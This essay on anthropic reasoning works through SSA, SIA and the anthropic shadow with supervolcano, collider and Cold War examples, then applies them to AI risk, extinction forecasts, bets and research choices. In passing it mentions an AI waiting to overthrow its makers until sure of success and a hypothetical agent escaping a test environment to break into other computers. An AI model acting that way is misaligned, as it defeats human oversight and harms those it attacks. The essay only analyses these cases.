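To decide which comparison fits, Thomas starts with an ordinary coin and changes one thing at a time. Jacob tosses a coin many times to estimate its chance of landing heads. His dog, Gemma, gets excited by portraits and has a known chance of barking whenever she sees heads. She doesn't bark. Her silence would suggest that there were few heads if Jacob hadn't counted them, but he has, so it gives him no further evidence about the coin. In this analogy, heads stand for eruptions and barks for fatal eruptions.

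Next, Thomas imagines Jill, who lives on Mars at the same time as Jack. Martians face no danger from eruptions, so Jill would exist whatever happened on Earth, and she could have discovered that an eruption had killed everyone there. She finds the same record as Jack, and she can estimate the chance of an eruption just as Jacob estimates the chance of heads.

Jack and Jill can share almost all their evidence. Both know the record, the chance of surviving an eruption, and that Jack exists and belongs to a late generation of Earthlings. Their evidence differs only in that Jack knows "I am Jack" and Jill knows "I am Jill". Whatever the chance of an eruption, their shared evidence leaves each of them with two possibilities, being Jack or being Jill. If the two are equally likely, learning which is true can't favour a high chance of eruptions or a low one.

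An obvious reply is that Jack, unlike Jill, can be sure without looking that there was no fatal eruption. Thomas answers that Jack infers this from the existence of his generation, which Jill also knows about. Without that kind of information, Jack couldn't rule out being a Martian.

### What the 5.5 measures

The calculation behind the 5.5 is correct, but it answers Ćirković's question, which is how often survivors will find an eruption in their past if the chance of one is 1/2. A forecaster wants to know how likely an eruption is, given that they have found one in 11 generations. Ćirković's question concerns the 1,393 surviving worlds in the table's left-hand column, which average one eruption each. The forecaster has to compare the two columns in the bottom row, where nearly all the worlds have the lower chance.

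The count does shift Jack towards the higher chance if he learns it last. Knowing only that humanity has survived, he favours the lower chance by 281 to 1. He then learns that there was one eruption, more than he expected, and the odds fall to 72 to 1. Anyone who concludes from that last change alone that eruptions must be much more common than the record suggests ignores the 281 to 1 that Jack started from. Thomas calls this mistake base-rate neglect. Similarly, a negative test is good evidence that a patient is healthy, but if the patient was very likely to be ill before the test, illness may still be more likely afterwards.

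He treats eruptions that nobody could survive in the same way. Jack can be sure that his past contains none, and should conclude that their chance is close to zero. An estimate of exactly zero is probably too low, because a chance can't be negative, but the same is true if you estimate a zero chance of heads for a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row.

The 2019 estimate of natural extinction risk shows how much this question matters. If humans face a constant extinction rate of μ per year, their chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Over the roughly 200,000 years humans have existed, a rate of 1 in 100 million gives a 99.8% chance of survival, while a rate of 7 in 100,000 gives less than one in a million. Survival therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about a million.

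Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then corrected for the time humans needed to become able to study their own history. They took survival through that period as given and asked how much evidence survival since then added. In the extreme case where that period lasted the whole 200,000 years, survival adds nothing, and the million-fold evidence disappears. Thomas objects that surviving that long is itself the evidence, because a species with a high extinction rate would hardly ever do so. When he includes it, he gets the factor of a million again.

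Tegmark and Bostrom estimated from the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, that sterilising events are typically at least 2.5 billion years apart. If such events were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. Thomas gets at least 4.5 billion years, at a similar level of confidence, from the fact that none has happened here in 13.7 billion years. In this case, correcting for the anthropic shadow made the universe look more dangerous than the evidence suggested.

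### Is "I exist" evidence?

The argument about Jill assumes that she should match her credences to the chances in the usual way. Someone might doubt this, because the number of people who ever live depends on whether an eruption kills everyone.

Thomas illustrates the worry with Jacob, who knows he exists but has forgotten who he is. Jacob thinks two possible worlds are equally likely, one with 10 people and one with 100. His chance of being Jacob is 1 in 10 in the small world and 1 in 100 in the large one, so remembering who he is favours the small world by ten to one. If a coin toss affects how many people there are, Jacob therefore can't match his credence in heads to its chance both before and after he remembers, unless "I exist" is also evidence for the large world.

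*Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Radford Neal, 2006) describes two rules that philosophers have proposed for such cases. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), a person should reason as if they were a random member of all the actual observers in some reference class, such as all humans. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), a person should treat their own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist.

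Jessica Taylor's *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* describes both rules as procedures. Under SSA, you pick a possible world according to its ordinary probability, excluding worlds without observers, and then pick one of its observers at random. SIA works the same way, except that you first multiply each world's probability by its number of observers.

The self-sampling assumption (SSA) and the self-indication assumption (SIA) give different answers to the doomsday argument. Suppose that there will be either a billion humans in total or a trillion, with equal probability, and that you are roughly the 46-millionth. Under SSA, you are 1,000 times as likely to have that position if the total is a billion, so you should expect humanity to end early. Under SIA, the fact that you exist first makes the larger total 1,000 times as likely as the smaller one, which exactly cancels this effect.

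A small example shows how each rule treats the shadow. It comes from trammell, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post in which Rose (2024) shared Thomas's paper, *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. In the example, Earth lasts one or two periods, with one observer in each. It is equally likely to be safe or to have a 50% risk of extinction after the first period.

| Possible world | Probability | Observers in period 1 | Observers in period 2 |
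|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, and life ends after period 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| Risky, but life survives | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

In period 1, a follower of SIA thinks there is a 50% chance that Earth is risky. A follower of SSA thinks it is 60%, because a random observer is more likely to be in period 1 if there is no period 2. In period 2, the world in which life ended is no longer possible. The two that remain have the same number of observers, so followers of both rules give the risky one a probability of 1/3, as would a Martian watching from outside. If survival were not evidence about the risk, they would stay at 50%.

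The two rules also agree in Taylor's Cold War example. She supposes two equally likely hypotheses, that the war had a 99% chance of destroying humanity or that it had a 10% chance, and that as many people live after the war as lived before it. Once the war is over, both rules favour the lower risk by 90 to 1, because humanity had a 90% chance of surviving under that hypothesis and a 1% chance under the other. She finds that the rules disagree only when the worlds that are still possible have different populations.

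Thomas follows neither rule. He thinks people should match their credences to known chances in normal situations, as when Jacob knows who he is and is about to toss a coin. Otherwise, nobody could estimate the chance of heads without first working out how the toss might affect the future population, or how much evidence their own existence provides. He considers it a bizarre question what someone should believe with no idea who, where or when they are, and there he is content to "let the chips fall where they may". He admits this approach is likely to be controversial.

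### The strongest case for the shadow

The anthropic shadow is more plausible if the universe contains many planets with life. In the comments on Rose's post, Scott Alexander compares it with the explanation for Earth's convenient distance from the Sun. Most planets can't support life, but nobody should be surprised to live on one that can. With enough planets, a few will also escape even very frequent catastrophes, so the existence of survivors doesn't show that catastrophes are rare.

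Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, found a small effect of this kind with only two planets. When the risk is either 50% or 10%, survivors who follow SIA give the higher risk a 36% chance, and survivors who follow SSA give it 39%. With one planet, both would give it 36%.

The effect is larger with 1,000 planets that are all safe or all have a 50% risk. It also matters whether anyone lives before the danger. These are the probabilities that a survivor should give to the risky hypothesis:

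| | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| One planet | 33% | 33% |
| 1,000 planets, with observers before and after the danger | 40% | 33% |
| 1,000 planets, with observers only after the danger | 50% | 33% |

When people live both before and after the danger, a follower of SSA would begin with a 57% credence that the planets are risky and end at 40% after taking survival into account. Survival therefore still halves the odds. The remaining difference comes from the doomsday argument, as trammell points out. Both commenters thought that a full anthropic shadow would require an odd reference class, containing only people at the same point in their civilisation's history, and trammell believed that nobody had argued for one.

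But no special reference class is needed when observers exist only after the danger. Every observer is then a survivor, whether the planets are risky or safe, so being a survivor isn't evidence for either. Most of the catastrophes Ćirković and colleagues study fit this case, since they struck long before there were people. Turchin and two anonymous co-authors defend the anthropic shadow partly on this ground, claiming that observers of the relevant kind appeared only about 50 years ago.

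Someone who accepts this defence can use the 5.5 after all. In Jack's table, they would ignore how many worlds survived and compare only the shares of surviving worlds that had one eruption, 39% and 10%. They would then be 80% confident that the chance of an eruption is 1/2, compared with 1.4% under Thomas's method.

The defence assumes that every planet faces the same risk. Finnveden notes that if each planet independently has an equal chance of being risky or safe, the two rules agree again. Of 1,000 such planets, about 250 risky ones and 500 safe ones survive, so a survivor has a 1 in 3 chance of being on a risky one. Volcanoes and asteroids probably threaten some planets much more than others, so the defence works better for a danger that depends on the laws of physics, such as vacuum decay.

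SSA's answer also depends on who else is in the reference class. Suppose the universe contains a million other observers who, like Jill, are safe from the danger. A random observer is then about twice as likely to be one of the survivors if the planets are safe as if they are risky, so SSA gives the risky hypothesis about 33%. Neal objects to any such dependence. He thinks choosing a reference class reflects no belief about the world, so the choice should not change what anyone believes about the facts.

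SIA removes the shadow for any number of planets, but it has the problem of strongly favouring theories with more observers. If two theories are equally plausible on ordinary evidence, but the universe contains ten intelligent species on one and ten trillion on the other, a follower of SIA should favour the larger number by a trillion to one, and almost no experiment could change their mind. Neal doubts that such extreme cases offer any clear lesson. He recommends instead that people use everything they remember as evidence, and ask how likely it is that someone with exactly those memories exists. In the examples here, that gives the same 33% as SIA.

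Turchin accepts that SIA weakens the shadow but thinks some of it remains. He imagines a natural nuclear reactor in the core of every Earth-like planet, with an even chance of exploding and killing everything in any 100 million years. Earth's chance of lasting 4.5 billion years would be about 1 in 35 trillion. In a safer universe, where the reactors had an even chance of exploding in any 200 million years, about 6 million times as many planets would survive, so a follower of SIA should expect to live in that one. Turchin replies that there may be a minimum level of danger that all habitable planets share. That reply works only for someone who is nearly certain that no safer universe is possible. If they gave the safer universe even a 1 in 1,000 chance beforehand, the odds under SIA would be almost 6,000 to 1 in its favour.

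Near misses also limit what the anthropic shadow can hide, even for people who accept it. A common danger would leave signs unless it almost always killed everyone. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with the point that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. If such wars were very likely, most people would live after at least one of them and could find its traces. With Ćirković's figures, the survivors of 110 periods should find about ten eruptions in their past, and the probability that they would find none is about 1 in 36,000.

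### Full Indexical Conditioning

A newer method combines Neal's approach with SSA. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, call it Full Indexical Conditioning. A reasoner, whom they name Alice, treats two things as her evidence: that someone with all her memories and characteristics exists, and that a random draw from the reference class would pick her. The probability of this evidence is:

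P(Alice exists) × P(the draw picks Alice, given that she exists)

A larger population makes it more likely that someone exactly like Alice exists, but less likely that the draw picks her.

Brewer and colleagues apply the method to the origin of life rather than to catastrophes. They find that Alice learns little from her own existence about how easily observers arise. If there are a million suitable planets, her existence is evidence against the chance of observers arising on each planet being much below one in a million, but it hardly helps her distinguish between higher chances.

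The same calculation works for survival. Suppose observers exist only after the danger, and each has a tiny chance ε of being exactly like Alice. If the 1,000 planets are risky, about 500 observers exist, so the probability of her evidence is 500ε × 1/500, or ε. If the planets are safe, it is 1,000ε × 1/1,000, which is also ε. The shadow is complete because surviving leaves Alice's estimate that the planets are risky at 50%.

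Brewer and colleagues think survival can be evidence in other circumstances. If a calamity struck the whole world and Alice lived through it, she should take her survival as some evidence that a large share of humanity had survived. People existed before the calamity, so the reference class includes both those who died and those who lived.

They also argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions, as long as the class is large enough for the question. For Alice's question about the planets, a class that contains only survivors may be too small. If she adds a million observers whom the danger can't affect, her evidence becomes about twice as likely on the safe hypothesis as on the risky one, and her credence that the planets are risky falls to about 33%. If there are no such observers, it stays at 50%. Alice would therefore have to know who else lives in the universe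 before she could say how dangerous the past was, whereas on Thomas's view Jack can simply count the eruptions.

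## What survival so far says about AI risk

Companies have released one generation of AI systems after another, and humanity is still alive. To see what this shows, consider a made-up example in which there have been ten generations and someone starts out thinking that three hypotheses are equally likely.

| Hypothesis | Chance of surviving ten generations | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
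| Steady danger: each generation has a 5% chance of destroying humanity | 60% | 33.3% | 23.0% |
| Threshold: AI is dangerous only above a level of capability that no system has reached | 100% | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| No danger: AI never threatens humanity | 100% | 33.3% | 38.5% |

If the danger is a steady 5% per generation, humanity's chance of surviving ten generations is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Survival is therefore only mild evidence against steady danger. It would take 45 generations of survival to cut the odds of that hypothesis to a tenth of their original value. A larger steady danger would be easier to rule out. At 20% per generation, humanity would have had an 11% chance of lasting this long, and the credence in steady danger would now be about 5%.

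Survival so far was certain under both the threshold hypothesis and the hypothesis of no danger, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Many pessimists believe something like the threshold hypothesis. In his 2022 list, Yudkowsky argues that an AI will not seriously consider overthrowing its makers until it fully expects to succeed. The reply that nothing terrible has happened yet is an argument against steady danger, which is not his view.

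The risk ahead can even grow while humanity survives. At the start, the person in the table gave the first generation a 1.7% chance of destroying humanity, all from steady danger. Suppose that if the threshold hypothesis is true, the eleventh generation has a 10% chance of crossing the threshold, and a system that crosses it has a 90% chance of killing everyone. The risk from the eleventh generation is then 4.6%, including 3.5 percentage points from the threshold.

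None of this depends on an observation selection effect. *Anthropics made easy?* treats humanity's survival of the Cold War as evidence that the Cold War was less dangerous, and the same reasoning applies to the AI systems already built. But nuclear weapons existed throughout the Cold War, so surviving it was a direct test of the danger, whereas nobody has yet tested a machine above the threshold. The strongest case for the anthropic shadow doesn't apply to AI, because it requires observers who exist only after the danger, and people existed long before AI.

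### Near misses

A record of narrow escapes can be better evidence about risk than survival alone. Suppose that under steady danger, each generation has a 5% chance of destroying humanity and a 50% chance of coming close without doing so. The chance that ten generations pass with neither is 0.45^10, or about 1 in 3,000. A history without narrow escapes would then be much stronger evidence against steady danger than survival alone is.

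An event counts in this calculation only if it could have killed everyone with somewhat worse luck. Suppose an AI agent gets out of a test environment and breaks into another company's computers before anyone stops it. If the agent could not have destroyed humanity whatever happened next, then humanity did not narrowly escape extinction. Most AI incidents that people call near misses probably could not have caused extinction either.

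Such incidents can still help distinguish hypotheses that survival can't, because they show how AI systems behave. If such a break-in is 90% likely on the threshold hypothesis and 30% likely if AI will never be dangerous, then seeing one triples the odds of the first hypothesis relative to the second. These likelihoods are hard to estimate, and people who disagree about AI will disagree about them too.

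### Pessimists who never get the chance to grow old

Point 37 of Yudkowsky's list describes another gap in the evidence. In many fields, he writes, bright young people start out optimistic, reality proves them wrong, and they become cynical veterans who warn the next generation. A field whose first major failure kills everyone never produces such veterans. He concludes that people who suspect they are in such a field should "do the Bayesian thing" and adopt the veterans' cynicism now.

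This argument is partly right. If failure leaves no survivors, a lack of disillusioned survivors is not a sign of safety, because there would be none however dangerous the field was. People who can predict that they will become more pessimistic should also be more pessimistic already, by the same averaging rule that the mushroom eater misapplied.

But the average has to include the futures in which things go well. Suppose, based on other fields, that the first serious attempt at something this difficult fails 60% of the time. An observer on Mars who saw humanity's attempt fail would become 95% confident that alignment is very hard, and one who saw it succeed would be only 10% confident. People on Earth should therefore be 61% confident now (0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 10%). Being 95% confident would mean treating the failure as if it had already happened. Someone who listened only to future veterans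 on Earth would end up at 10%, because all of those veterans would come from successful attempts.

The argument then depends on where the 60% comes from. Yudkowsky's example is the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, whose organisers hoped that a carefully chosen group could make significant progress in one summer on machines that use language and improve themselves. The problems were far harder than that, though researchers did eventually build machines that use language, after decades of failed attempts. The history of such fields is good evidence that beginners underestimate difficulty, but weaker evidence of how often a first attempt fails when people have prepared for it. Christiano's objection also applies, since researchers who can study small failures along the way may become cynical veterans in time to be useful.

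### Lucky accidents

Some writers suspect that humanity has already survived by luck. Yudkowsky asked in a post whether slower economic growth would improve the chances of a good outcome from AI. One commenter argued that people can't infer how probable they are from being alive, because they can't see the branches in which everyone died. For all we know, the commenter wrote, only the two recessions of the 2000s have kept humanity alive, and in the most probable surviving branches a war over Cuba in 1963 sent the economy back to steam and horses.

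People can't perceive the weight of their own branch, but they can reason about it. As in Taylor's Cold War example, someone who initially considers a 90% share of surviving branches and a 1% share equally likely should favour 90% by 90 to 1 after finding humanity alive. The comment is right only about people who already know the share is 1%. They should conclude that they were lucky, and their survival gives them no reason to change their minds about the share.

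The suggestion about recessions is harder to judge, because it credits a particular setback with saving everyone. LessWrong users considered the same reasoning after a mechanical failure stopped the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008. Some people had feared that the collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole or something else able to destroy the Earth. Commenters online joked that it had to break down, because otherwise nobody would be there to notice. Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, asked how many times in a row the collider would have to fail before readers took this explanation seriously.

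One reader calculated that after 13 failures, the collider would be more likely deadly than not. This reader assumed that the collider had a one in a billion chance of being deadly and that, if harmless, it had a one in five chance of breaking down on any attempt. If it was deadly, living observers were certain to see it fail. Each failure therefore multiplied the odds that it was deadly by five, and 13 failures multiplied them by more than a billion.

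A commenter called simon2 found the mistake. The collider is equally likely to break down whether or not it would destroy the Earth, so breaking down is no evidence either way. Here are 2,000 possible worlds, starting with even odds to keep the numbers simple:

| | Collider fails | Collider works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would destroy the Earth | 200 | 800, with nobody left | 1,000 |
| It is harmless | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

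The collider is deadly in half of the 400 worlds where people see it fail. The reader who arrived at 13 left out a step. If people know only that they are alive after the first attempt, they could be in any of 200 deadly worlds or 1,000 harmless ones, so survival favours harmlessness by five to one. Learning that the collider failed then favours danger by five to one, which brings the odds back to even. Thomas found that the two effects also cancel in his supervolcano example.

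Benja Fallenstein, another commenter, compared the collider to a prison with 10,000 inmates. Every morning, the guards choose nine tenths of the remaining prisoners at random and take them away, and nobody knows whether the guards free them or shoot them. On the fourth morning, you are the only one left. You have learned nothing about what happened to the others, because you were equally likely to be the last one left in either case. This holds even though every living person from the prison would still be inside if the guards shot the others, while you would be a rare exception if the guards freed them.

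The economist Robin Hanson said this side of the argument had persuaded him. Yudkowsky said he was using the self-sampling assumption without the self-indication assumption, adding, "I know it's wrong but I don't have any better approach to take." Jessica Taylor's *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* later treated the collider as largely similar to her Cold War example, in which the two assumptions agree. A commenter on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, another LessWrong post about the collider, compared it to a device that might be a bomb. The commenter argued that being a bomb doesn't make a device less likely to explode, so repeated failures don't make it more likely that the device is a bomb.

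A hundred failures in a row would still need an explanation. Commenters suggested ordinary ones, such as a design flaw or a secret group of saboteurs who believed the machine was dangerous. Either would make repeated failure likely, and both were much more plausible beforehand than the end of the world.

This mistake can be dangerous. *No Anthropic Evidence* describes a game with a hidden coin, in which the player can be shot only if that coin landed tails. Each round she tosses another coin, whose chance of landing heads doesn't depend on the hidden coin, so even a thousand heads in a row give her no evidence about how the hidden coin landed. If she keeps playing, her chance of dying is at most 50%, but if she takes the run of heads as a warning and quits, it is 75%.

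The reasoning about the collider's breakdowns also applies to the recessions of the 2000s. Suppose AI either would have killed everyone by now without the recessions or was never going to. If the recessions were equally likely in both cases, living through them is no evidence for either. Only a history without recessions would have been informative, because survivors would then know that AI had not needed slowing down.

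### Do accidents happen because survivors need them?

It would be different if danger made the failures more common. The physicists Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proposed a theory that nature tends to prevent machines that would produce large numbers of Higgs particles. The US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider after workers had dug a quarter of its tunnel, and Nielsen and Ninomiya counted this as weak evidence for their theory, according to a quotation in the comments on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*. They warned that the collider at Geneva might also close "under mysterious circumstances". They suggested a test in which its operators would draw a card from a deck of 100 million hearts and one spade, and give up the search for the Higgs if they drew the spade.

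This theory predicts that such machines will fail far more often than chance, engineering and politics can explain. The collider went into operation, and in 2012 its physicists announced that they had found the Higgs. An observation selection effect is much weaker. It changes what survivors find without changing how often anything happens, so a Martian watching many planets would see colliders break down at the usual rate.

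Anatoly Karlin (2025), in *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, predicts an unusual number of setbacks for AI. He thinks that if powerful AI is close, dangerous and hard to align, people should expect a catastrophe by the early 2030s that leaves survivors but delays AI by years or decades. His two main candidates are a war between the United States and China over Taiwan and a bioterror attack connected with AI, which might lead to a worldwide taboo against AI. He also suggests that such a selection effect may be why the most advanced chip factories are on an island that China claims.

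Karlin's argument relies on the strong self-sampling assumption, a variant of SSA under which people should reason as if their present moment of experience were randomly chosen from all such moments. Humanity has a vast future only in worlds that avoid destruction, so most moments belong to those worlds. People in those worlds would remember or simulate our time. He concludes that we are probably in the past of a world that survives, and that something will therefore happen to save it.

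The Taiwan example from earlier shows what this requires. There, an attack happened in 10% of all worlds and 25% of surviving ones. Suppose that every world contains the same number of people today, and that the survivors go on to have a vast number of descendants. The answer then depends on the rule for reasoning about observers, and on whether the survivors create simulated people who can't tell that they aren't living now:

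| Method | Credence in an attack on Taiwan |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chance | 10% |
| SIA, without simulations | 10% |
| SSA, without simulations | 8% |
| SIA, with 1,000 simulated copies of today's population in each surviving world | 25% |

Without simulations, a large future population does not support Karlin's conclusion. As in the doomsday argument, its effects cancel under SIA. Under SSA, it counts as evidence against the surviving worlds and makes an attack slightly less likely than ordinary chance suggests. The conclusion requires large numbers of simulated people who have the same evidence as we do. People who merely remember 2025 do not qualify, because they know that the year is over.

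*Prediction Markets Have an Anthropic Bias to Deal With*, a reply to Karlin, also argues that he names the wrong rule and is really using SIA. It accepts SIA but questions whether the rule implies a great future for humanity, since the many observers could be aliens, conscious machines or even clever dolphins.

Karlin estimates that a conventional war would set AI back by about five years. Turchin, who takes the anthropic shadow seriously, replied that this would not produce enough extra observers, and that the delay would have to last perhaps 1,000 years, with civilisation staying at roughly today's level. He imagined constant drone warfare that destroyed every large computing centre and chip factory but left small workshops able to build more drones. A harsher critic on LessWrong called the theory "literal magic" under another name. This critic thought that few people would listen to a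 claim that a God-given power of the soul protects civilisation from extinction, and that replacing the soul with anthropics didn't improve the claim.

Karlin admits that his assumption about observers may be false, in which case people could build the machine and die. He also lists what he would expect to see if he were right, including stranger events, rising international tension and more conspiracy theories. These are poor tests because they have many ordinary causes. A better test would be whether disasters that slow AI happen more often than good forecasters expect. In May 2025, according to Karlin, traders on the betting site Polymarket gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of that year a 12% chance. No invasion came. If the selection effect had doubled the chance to 24%, this outcome favours the ordinary forecast by 0.88 to 0.76, or less than 1.2 to 1, so settling the question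 would take many such forecasts.

### Forecasts that only survivors can score

No prediction of human extinction has come true. Commenters on *Horrible LHC Inconsistency* discussed checking how often scientific doomsayers had been right. One pointed out that the success rate was obviously zero for predictions that the whole Earth would be destroyed. Another asked what evidence they could use other than warnings of smaller disasters.

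Predictions of human extinction have a success rate of zero in every world where somebody is alive to calculate it, whether the risk is large or small. Humanity's survival is evidence about the risk, as the ten generations showed, but the number of failed predictions adds nothing to it. If 20 people had predicted the end of the world for the same day, the failure of all 20 predictions would be no stronger evidence about the danger than the failure of one. It would be evidence about the 20 people's judgment, especially if they had been nearly certain. Survival counts much less against somebody who gave each generation of AI a 5% chance of destroying humanity.

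Scoring rules have the same problem. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurs and 0 for one that doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the true chance of extinction is 10%, and compare a forecaster who gives that figure with one who says extinction is impossible:

| | Forecast of 10% | Forecast of 0% |
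|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives (90% of worlds) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Humanity dies out (10% of worlds) | 0.81 | 1 |
| Average over all worlds | 0.09 | 0.10 |

A forecaster who gives extinction an accurate probability has a better expected score than one who underestimates it, but a worse score if humanity survives. Since scores can only be compared if people survive, a competition that rewards the best scores encourages people to give extinction too low a probability.

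Betting markets face a more basic problem. Suppose a contract pays $1 if humanity dies out by a certain date. Nobody could collect the money, so the contract is worth nothing to someone who plans to keep it, even if extinction is almost certain. The opposite contract pays $1 whenever its holder is alive to collect. *Prediction Markets Have an Anthropic Bias to Deal With* reported in 2025 that the large betting sites Polymarket and Kalshi had no market on human extinction, probably in large part for this reason.

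Extinction can still affect the price of other contracts. The same post illustrates this with a die. A contract pays $1 if the die shows 4, 5 or 6, but a roll of 1 cancels the bet and returns the stake. The contract is worth 60 cents and not 50, because three of the five rolls that count are winners. If extinction cancels bets in the same way, the price of a contract on any event E should be:

P(E given survival) = P(E) × (1 − P(extinction given E)) / (1 − P(extinction))

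In the Taiwan example, a contract on an attack would be worth 25 cents even though the chance of an attack is 10%, as long as everyone who was going to die died before the payout. A trader might attribute the 25-cent price to Karlin's selection effect, but it would only reflect that people don't value winnings they won't live to collect.

The effect was small in 2025 under realistic figures. The post's rough guess was a 3% chance that AI would destroy humanity that year, or 0.2% if China invaded Taiwan, which raised the value of an invasion contract from 9 cents to about 9.27. The effect would grow if traders came to see a large risk of extinction before the payout. Extinction after the payout makes no difference, because the losers are still alive to pay. Extinction also isn't exactly like a cancelled bet, because nobody returns a dead trader's stake. The post's solution is to bet with borrowed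 money, which a dead trader doesn't have to repay.

A market can avoid the problem by using a question that only needs to be settled if humanity survives. A question on the play-money site Manifold, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, asks whether Yudkowsky will then admit that he was wrong. Traders put the chance at 46%. That price reflects their guesses about Yudkowsky's behaviour and doesn't measure how likely humanity is to survive.

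### Paying the pessimist first

The economist Bryan Caplan bet Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world before 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid $100 upfront, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI whose goals don't match its makers' has not ended the world by the start of that year. Paying the pessimist first lets either side benefit from being right, since Yudkowsky can spend the $100 before the world ends and Caplan can collect the $200 if it survives.

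Caplan wins the bet if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface. He also wins if somebody deliberately uses an AI under their control to end the world in a particular way. To rule out clever excuses, the two men agreed that the world has not ended if everyone seems to be alive and nothing like a powerful AI has definitely appeared, even if a machine might be deceiving them.

Two-to-one stakes might seem to mean that the bet is fair to someone who gives extinction a 50% chance. But Yudkowsky has the use of the money for 13 years. If r is the annual interest rate after inflation, and both sides care only about the money and expect repayment in any world that survives, the break-even probability of extinction is:

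p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability of extinction |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 3% | 27% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | about 0% |

If real interest rates had been 5.5%, Caplan could have doubled his money without betting, and he described the bet as primarily a bet that they would stay below that level. Scott Sumner, another economist, asked how it differed from an ordinary loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage either if the world ended. Other readers doubted that both men would remember to settle, or that Yudkowsky would be able to pay. If there is a 20% chance that he doesn't pay even if the world survives, the break-even probability of the world ending falls from 35% to 19% at 2% interest.

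The bet is also weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. In the comments, he said that he had recently lost two bets of several thousand dollars, one on a Go match between a computer and a human champion and the other on the 2016 US election, while Caplan had never lost a public bet. He wanted to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world, and said the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view about the risk.

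A reader of Caplan's blog reported a narrower bet with Yudkowsky, in which the reader paid him $10 in 2008 and would receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survives. Yudkowsky owes money only in a world where he can pay and the reader can collect. Ignoring interest, he should accept these odds only if he thinks there is less than a 1% chance that such an AI is created and the world survives. He might think so because he expects such an AI to kill everyone, or because he doubts that anyone will build one in time for him to pay.

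*Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a second bet Caplan made on the same terms, with Greg Colbourn. Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by the start of 2030. Because the deadline stayed the same, Colbourn has less time to use the money than Yudkowsky did. With seven years to go and 2% interest, the break-even probability of the world ending would be 43%.

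Colbourn has also accepted a bet of €10,000 that AI will kill everyone by the end of 2027. In the discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, commenters debated whether such bets make sense for a pessimist who wants to donate the money to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development. The pessimist may have to set aside enough to cover the repayment to reassure the other side. One commenter argued that somebody who locks up $20,000 to receive $10,000 would do better to donate $10,000 of their own and keep the rest. When asked why he didn't borrow the money instead, Colbourn said he could get only loans backed by cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest. Being paid in advance helps a pessimist only if they can spend the money before the predicted extinction, and they can't spend whatever they have to lock up as a guarantee.

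## Choosing actions with surviving worlds in mind

Some people plan only for the worlds they think they can save. For example, a researcher might assume that AI will progress slowly because she expects everyone to die if it advances quickly. People defend risky plans in the same way, arguing that if the plan fails we die anyway, so we may as well assume it works.

The standard rule for decisions under uncertainty doesn't require her to assume anything. For each action, she multiplies her credence in each kind of world by the difference the action would make there, then adds the results:

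Expected gain = P(W1) × d1 + P(W2) × d2 + ...

P(W1) is her credence in the first kind of world, and d1 is how much the action changes the chance of survival in it. An action that lowers the chance has a negative d.

Suppose she gives fast progress a 90% chance. She can develop either a test for dangerous behaviour, which would be ready within a year, or a theory of how AI systems form goals, which would take ten years. For simplicity, assume the test is useful only if progress is fast and the theory only if it is slow. The gains are in percentage points of survival probability.

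| | Gain if progress is fast (90%) | Gain if progress is slow (10%) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick test | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Long theory | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |

She should work on the test. If she had assumed slow progress, she would have compared 6 with 0 and chosen the theory.

If the test would instead add only 0.1 points under fast progress, its expected gain falls to 0.09, and the theory is the better choice. She then makes the same choice she would have made by following the tempting argument, but she is still 90% sure that progress will be fast. If she later finds a better test, she can switch to it, which she would have no reason to do if she had talked herself into expecting slow progress.

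Assuming that progress will be slow gives the right ranking in one special case. If nothing she does makes a difference when progress is fast, every action's expected gain is 10% of its gain when progress is slow, so the order is the same as if slow progress were certain. But the 10% still matters if she cares about anything besides survival. Suppose a card player values winning at $100 and the time he would save by resigning at $1. He should resign once his chance of winning drops below 1%, but he never will if he assumes that he will draw the card he needs.

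### Yudkowsky's objections

In the second question of Yudkowsky's "Death With Dignity", an imaginary reader has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work, reasoning that all of humanity's hope lies in the worlds where it does. Yudkowsky tells the reader not to, and gives several reasons.

His main argument is that surviving worlds don't look like this. He thinks people in those worlds kept working from their real, bleak estimates until something turned out better than they expected, and by then they had the resources and good sense to use it. He adds that the particular miracle someone hopes for is much less likely than a miracle of any kind.

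That last point follows from probability alone. If there are 20 possible lucky breaks, each with an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one is 9.5%. A group that stakes everything on one break, and is certain to survive if it happens, has a 0.5% chance of survival. Preparing a little for all 20 is better only if the group can take advantage of more than about one in 19 of the breaks that happen. Yudkowsky evidently believes that general preparation is at least that useful, but this is an empirical claim about how rescues happen, and he gives no examples of rescues.

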